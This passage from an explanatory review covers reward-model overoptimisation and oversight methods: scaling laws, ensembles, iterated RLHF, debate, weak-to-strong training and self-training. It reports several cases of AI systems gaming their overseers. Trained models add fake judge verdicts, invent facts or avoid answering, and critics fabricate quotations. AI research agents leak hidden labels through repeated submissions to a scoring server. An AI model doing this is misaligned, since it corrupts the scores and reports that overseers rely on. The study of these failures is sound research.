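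Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most runs optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that had already learned from human examples how to follow instructions. The proxies were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, in which the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that the starting system averaged 0 and one point equalled one standard deviation.

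As in the example of the twenty answers, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold score under each method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system, and R the gain in average gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

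α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable for small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

For a best-of-n curve with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/2β = 2. The peak is therefore at a divergence of d² = 4 nats, where the gain is α²/4β = 1.

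| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.0 nats | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 4.0 nats | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With this proxy, drawing 60,000 answers would work about as well as drawing four. The curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 20 answers or going on to 1,000 would lose less than a tenth of the possible gain.

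For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that α hardly varied with the size of the proxy, while β fell as proxies grew. A small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 20 nats to about 106.

More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Optimising a larger system, with 6 billion parameters, brought a smaller gain because the system started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller system's, so it did not exploit the proxy any faster. Gao and colleagues tested only these two system sizes.

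At any given KL divergence, systems trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score as those trained without it. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra proxy point would bring a fixed fraction of a gold point:

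variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the gold score would rise by half of every gain in the proxy score and would never decline. Heavy-tailed noise could behave differently, but Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the decline is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

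The same shape appears with other kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a rubric as the proxy, meaning a list of criteria that an answer should meet. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score climbed to 72%.

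The true reward often rises at first, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a system with a few possible outputs. One proxy overrates bad outputs that the system rarely gives. Selecting outputs that score highly on this proxy first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A second proxy overrates an output that the system already gives often, and selecting by that proxy lowers the true reward from the start.

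### How much data supports how much pressure

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model and test it. In the model, there is a large pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and allows the system a KL divergence of at most K. The system's average gain in gold score then satisfies

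gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M.

The limit from K uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new behaviour is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old behaviour. The starting system picks answers without any knowledge of their gold scores, so its gains follow a normal distribution around zero. Setting f to t times the gain, for any positive number t, gives

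t × average gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives a limit of σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gives an average gain of zero. Of the compared answers, about 2pM suit the prompt. Even with exact gold scores for all of these, a system could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of no gain.

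Suppose M is 300,000 and p is 0.001. Then 2pM is 600, and log 601 is about 6.4. The bound grows with K until K reaches 6.4 nats, where the bound is 3.6σ, and stays constant after that. Best-of-n selection reaches that divergence at about 1,600 answers. Ten times as much data would raise the maximum only to 4.2σ, at 8.7 nats.

The parameter p represents how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. Its value is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real system. If p were 0.0001, the bound would stop growing at 4.1 nats. The formula therefore shows how the sensible amount of pressure changes with the data, but a developer cannot use it to calculate that amount.

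The formula also has a ceiling but no decline. Aouad and colleagues prove that some proxies come within a constant factor of the ceiling, and those proxies give each answer its expected gold score in light of the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder may be useless, but on average it does no harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from networks that extrapolate badly, and it can begin before the ceiling. (The guarantee that a good proxy exists also needs p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p at 0.001, that takes 8 million comparisons, so at 300,000 only the ceiling applies.)

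Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy.

The peaks followed the predicted pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results, as did adding random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

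A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square-root formula did. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range, although tests on the larger proxies with clean labels favoured the square root. The experiment therefore supports the exact formula less strongly than it supports the conclusion that gains grow very slowly with data. It increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and did not train any system by reinforcement learning.

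### What the extra proxy score consists of

A more recent experiment examined what systems learn to do when they gain proxy score without gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the average of two gold models with 8 billion parameters each, and trained systems and proxies of 1 to 2 billion. They measured the share of the proxy gain that had no counterpart in the gold score:

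unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

By the end of reinforcement learning this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score levelled off and hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, and Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs.

Two of the proxies were equally accurate on test pairs, at 79.8%, but systems trained against them developed opposite faults that test accuracy had not revealed. One proxy was built on Alibaba's Qwen model and the other on Meta's Llama. The Qwen proxy was more accurate when both had equal data, so Wang and colleagues matched the two by training it on only 3,000 comparisons from the shared pool. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and systems trained against it invented facts 97% to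 100% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Systems trained against it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the system, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

More data reduced the problem. When systems picked the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

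Careless averaging can hide a failure even when the true score is reliable. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and the true score came from labelled answers. During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed near zero.

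Accuracy, however, dropped from 50% to 7%, because the share of replies that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The true score was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. Its average fell from 0.10 before training, with 50% of answers right and 40% wrong, to 0.03 afterwards, with about 7% right and 4% wrong. On this scale, a model that guesses scores almost the same as one that gives no usable answer.

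The proxy rewarded length beyond the model's limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The answer had to come last, so the limit often cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A new test that allows longer replies would settle this.

### Several proxies at once

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that only one of them overrates should stand out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

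Suppose five proxies each give a sound answer 3 points. Four of them give a bad answer 2 points, but the fifth gives it 9. The bad answer has the higher average score, 3.4 to 3, but the sound answer has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. The sound answer also ranks first if half the variance of each answer's scores is subtracted from its average, because the bad answer then drops to about −0.5 while the sound answer stays at 3.

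Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did once the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large and lost much of its performance as a result.

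Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained a language model five times and trained five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

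Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked best. On a summarisation task, their choices beat the starting system's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. They still failed where all the members shared an error. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained them. Summaries also doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers.

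*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, and the trained system approaches the one their average score favours. Any bias the members share remains in that average, however many members there are.

Combining proxies from different model families does not always help either. Wang and colleagues trained a system on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a Llama proxy. Outside AI judges preferred its answers to the starting system's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a system trained on the Qwen proxy alone. The answers also became much longer. An ensemble of two is very small, but the result is a reason to doubt that Coste and colleagues' success carries over to other settings. Comparing five copies of one model can reveal mistakes that come from chance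 in training, but these may be a small part of a real proxy's error.

### Fresh judgements during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes, so that the proxy learns about the system's current answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, and that α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then higher than with a single round by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

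In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score dropped below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. The slowdown broadly matches the prediction, but β did not stay constant because the proxies improved.

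Two choices made the most difference. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original system was safer than continuing from the previous round's system, because systems that had overoptimised rarely recovered. In the runs that always continued from the previous system, the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds. Better feedback may therefore come too late for a system that has already overoptimised, and it matters when a developer stops optimising.

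Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a system against a proxy, check a small sample of its work with an expert, and stop training when the expert's scores begin to fall. The expert then writes detailed criticism of new outputs, and the proxy learns from it before training resumes. A strong AI model served as the expert. In one task Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in another Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety research.

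The measure of success was performance gap recovered, which here means the share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores that the tested method achieved.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy updated through its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
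| Proxy updated by further training | 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Changing the proxy's instructions helped with the stories but not with the research plans. Further training worked much better, and those proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals without waiting for a decline. Proxies that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed sooner than those that also learned from the written criticism. These methods greatly reduced the number of expert judgements needed, but even the more efficient ones required thousands, many of them to check for overoptimisation.

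Wang and colleagues instead used gold scores during training. Each answer had some chance of an audit, in which the gold score replaced the proxy score and the system received a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They held the product of audit probability and penalty size constant. Auditing 20% of answers with small penalties produced a system that beat the starting one 71.4% of the time. Auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely better than the 66.6% without audits. Rare, large penalties made training erratic because a few answers dominated each update. At 512 answers per step for 600 steps, the better scheme required about 61,000 audits, which is practical with a gold model but would be a great deal of work for people.

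### The gold model is also a proxy

Write G for the gold model's score. As with a reward model fitted to human choices, the proxy's full error has two parts:

Û − U = (Û − G) + (G − U)

Experiments that use a gold model can measure only the first part, so if a proxy learns the gold model's mistakes, a system that exploits those mistakes appears to improve.

Gao and colleagues print an example in which the gold model, which is supposed to represent the truth, is plainly wrong, though they don't remark on the error. The question is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a confused sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55. One riddle is little evidence about averages.

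Such errors are harder to notice when the evaluator and the proxy were trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their systems with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, then with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, so the first evaluation had made the systems look better than they were. This weakness is greater in the gold-model design, because the evaluator itself produces the proxy's training labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem outside the laboratory, where a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels misses the same errors as the judge.

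Wang and colleagues compared their gold scores with the verdicts of judges from a model family unrelated to the systems in the experiment, and the two agreed on about 86% of pairs. Their main findings are therefore unlikely to be quirks of the gold models, but they could still reflect a preference that all current language models share, such as one for a certain style of prose.

The conclusions are also limited because most of these systems were far smaller than the ones companies now deploy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of doing so. The position of a peak also depends on the proxy, the gold model and the training method, so none of the divergences above is a safe limit for another system. The general shape of the curves and the benefit of more data are better supported,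 because they recur across different models and research groups.

A gold model also cannot stand in for a person who is easy to fool. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it was not. A gold model fitted to those people's choices would have given the hand the top score, so the trick would have counted as a success in any experiment that used the model.

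## Experiments in which the right answer is hidden from the supervisor

Experimenters can test supervision directly with exam questions, because each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on a reward model's score. They know the answers but hide them from the supervisor, either a person without the relevant training or a small AI model. The supervisor judges or trains a more capable model, and the experimenters mark the results against the answer key. Here U is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the supervisor's verdict is the proxy Û.

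In an experiment with a gold model, the training labels are usually right by definition, so only the fitted proxy can be wrong. When the right answer is hidden from the supervisor, the supervisor can also mislabel the training data, and developers should expect such mistakes when a system knows more than the people who train it. Researchers have tried giving the supervisor help from AI, training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels in the hope that it will be more accurate than the labels, and letting a model judge its own work.

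### Help for the judge

Suppose people with no medical training answer medical exam questions with a chatbot's help, and experimenters compare their results with those of doctors. The help works if the non-experts do nearly as well as the doctors. Researchers call this sandwiching because the chatbot's ability lies between those of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022 and tried it on question answering.

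The simplest kind of help is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend different answers and the judge picks one. Choosing between two answers is easier for the judge than scoring one, because errors that affect both answers equally cancel out. Kim and colleagues point out that the debaters' reasons also give the judge indirect evidence about the answers. A judge who cannot follow a long proof may be able to check the one step that the opposing debater disputes.

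Early results depended on what the judge could see. Many of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Debate helped in experiments led by Julian Michael in 2023 and Akbir Khan in 2024, where the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge usually sees the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters passing on evidence from the story rather than from better checking by the judge.

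*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in all three studies judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This baseline can make debate look better than it is, because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not have chosen is an unusually bad adviser.

Kim and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo (2023) and the stronger GPT-4o (2024). One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The questions came from QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge, and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the judge's accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

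| Debater for the right answer | Debater for the wrong answer | Judge | GPQA | QuALITY | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 52.7% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| None | None | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 46.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 52.8% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 55.4% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | 65.8% | 83.0% | 74.4% |
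| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 59.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 51.9% | 62.8% | 57.3% |

In Kim and colleagues' full results, assigning the stronger debater to the right answer raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. Using the stronger judge raised it by only 1.7 points on average across all four pairings of debaters, and lowered it by three points in one pairing. Kim and colleagues nevertheless infer that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. They base this on the pairing in which GPT-4o defended the right answer against GPT-4-Turbo, where replacing the GPT-4-Turbo judge with GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 74.4%.

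Most of the rise to 74.4% came from GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 65.0% without debate and 65.8% with it. When both debaters were GPT-4o, this judge did worse with debate than alone. On QuALITY, debate helped a lot, but a GPT-4o judge that could read the story scored 97.9%. The sample was small (94 verdicts per run on QuALITY), so differences of a few points mean little.

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who see everything. In their debates, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge gains nothing by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with a proposer who argued without a critic, and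 had no measurable effect in the other two. The gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could run the same comparison before relying on debate.

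Debate may help human judges even when it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but barely changed after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

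The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. A supervisor could therefore train on the confident verdicts and discard the others, but would then have no labels for most of the hard cases.

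The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, the debates strengthened that belief, and its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

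### Debate under training pressure

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse when a system is trained on its verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition mathematics problems. The system being trained was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. Neither the judge nor the training procedure used the answer key.

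Without a critic, the system's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to add comments that looked like the judge's verdict. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

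(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is only two points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. They are probably right, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop there.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote very long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. With a weaker judge, which had to answer briefly without working through the problem, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the standard judge.

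Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions without a critic. The system exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that scored solutions one at a time, because the comparing judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness. Comparing solutions does not remove a judge's bias towards one kind of answer, and training rewards the system for exploiting that bias. The critic's objections probably improved accuracy more than comparison alone would have.

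In another 2026 study, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, while their own still had much room to improve. They nevertheless expect debate training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critics.

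### A weak teacher and a strong student

Helping the judge is meant to improve the labels. A developer can also accept poor labels and hope that the trained model will be more accurate than the labels are. This can happen because of what a large model learns in pretraining. If it has already learned to recognize a correct program, the labels only need to show that the supervisor wants correct programs.

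OpenAI researchers tested this in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

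Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers. If the student trained on weak labels reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied every label, including the mistakes, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. The PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the large model reached only 62% when trained on correct answers, one extra point of student accuracy would raise the PGR by 0.5. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same measure.

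Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin depended on the task.

- **Language tasks.** On 22 sets of questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.
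- **Chess puzzles.** The smallest supervisors had almost no useful effect on much larger students. Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size helped substantially.
- **Reward models.** Students that learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were similar in size.

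The poor result for reward models matters most for approximating U, because developers use these models in place of U. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for systems much more capable than people. Students much stronger than their supervisors also showed a pattern like overoptimisation. Their accuracy rose and then fell within one pass through the training data, as they began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR for reward models, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

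More recent studies report better results on preference data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then labelled the rest to train students with 7 and 14 billion. The training took the small model's confidence in its labels into account. On questions from four online forums, these students beat their starting versions in 56.6% of comparisons on average, compared with 53.9% for students trained on the human labels. However, another preference model judged the comparisons, so these results have the weaknesses of a gold model.

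### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do part of this research. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong model with 4 billion, and a set of chat answers with hidden preference labels. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

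One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student can correct its teacher. It estimates how reliable the weak model is on each kind of example and combines its label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model prefers answer A, and on examples like this one it recognises the better answer 60% of the time. The strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

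(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

The student therefore learns to favour B, contrary to its teacher's label. After a round of training, the student's improved predictions replace the old ones and the method repeats the calculation.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success. They could submit as often as they liked, so they could try many random seeds and keep the best result. Some changed one prediction at a time and saw how the PGR changed, which revealed the hidden label. In a programming task, where the strong model had to predict whether code was correct, agents ran the code. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, but they disqualified the entries they caught. PGR was itself a proxy for finding methods that work in general, and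 the agents optimised it hard.

Tests on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they measured the large model's judgements too crudely, and they tried only one method at that scale.

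A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed proposals from 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents can evidently make fast progress when someone has already defined the failure and how to measure it.

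### What happens when the labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues doubt that strong students will reliably learn the right answers despite their supervisors' mistakes. They trained models of several sizes on CosmosQA, a set of common-sense reading questions with true-or-false labels, and reversed some of the labels at random. The table shows the models' accuracy on new questions with correct labels.

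| Labels reversed | GPT-2 | Phi-3.5 Mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 58.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| 40% | 57.7% | 76.8% | 56.4% |
| 100% | 35.0% | 16.2% | 12.1% |

When every label was wrong, the strongest model fitted its training data perfectly and got 12.1% of new questions right. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more capable models are more prone to learn errors. GPT-2, a much smaller model, learned both the task and its reversal less well.

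In the last row, 87.9% of Qwen's answers would be right if they were reversed, slightly more than when it learned from correct labels. The model had learned to separate true from false very well but had attached the wrong names to them. Nothing in its training could have shown that the names were wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner poses a similar problem, because behaviour alone cannot show whether a person is pursuing a goal or its opposite.

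Scattered errors did less damage. With 40% of the labels reversed, Phi-3.5 Mini answered 76.8% of questions correctly, well above the labels' own accuracy of 60%. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse at the same error rate, so size and general ability alone do not determine how much label errors harm a model's performance.

Burns and colleagues seem to report the opposite trend, with larger students agreeing less often with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But their labels came from a weak model, whose mistakes depend on details of each example and may be hard for another model to imitate. A complete reversal of the labels is the easiest error to learn. The danger for human supervision therefore depends less on how many mistakes people make than on how regular those mistakes are. If judges consistently approve confident answers on a subject they do not understand, a capable student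 can learn that rule as easily as it learned the reversed labels.

### A model that marks its own work

A developer can remove the weaker supervisor and train a model using its own judgements. The model writes several answers, ranks or criticises them, and trains on the ones it prefers. Kim and colleagues trace the idea to AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of those games determine who won, so AlphaZero always got the right answer at the end of a game, but a language model has no such check when it judges its own essays.

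Errors can grow when a model trains on its own majority answers. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. It answers three times, treats the majority answer as correct, and trains until it gives each answer as often as that answer would win the vote. The wrong answer wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Repeating the procedure raises this to 72%, then 80%, then 90%.

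On a question where the model starts 60% right, the same procedure makes it 90% right. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model's average accuracy stays at 50% while its answers become far more consistent. Someone who looked only at consistency would think the model had improved. Because its answers vary less, later rounds are also less likely to produce the alternative that would have exposed a mistake.

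Kim and colleagues tested one round of such training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model on correct labels with explanations. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each, and the researchers trained it on the resulting comparisons. On QuALITY, the first stage raised the largest model's accuracy from 51.5% to 61.6%, and the second lowered it to 53.7%. The second stage also lowered that model's accuracy on GPQA by 2.7 points, but it raised the smallest model's accuracy by 2.2 points on GPQA and 0.9 points on QuALITY.

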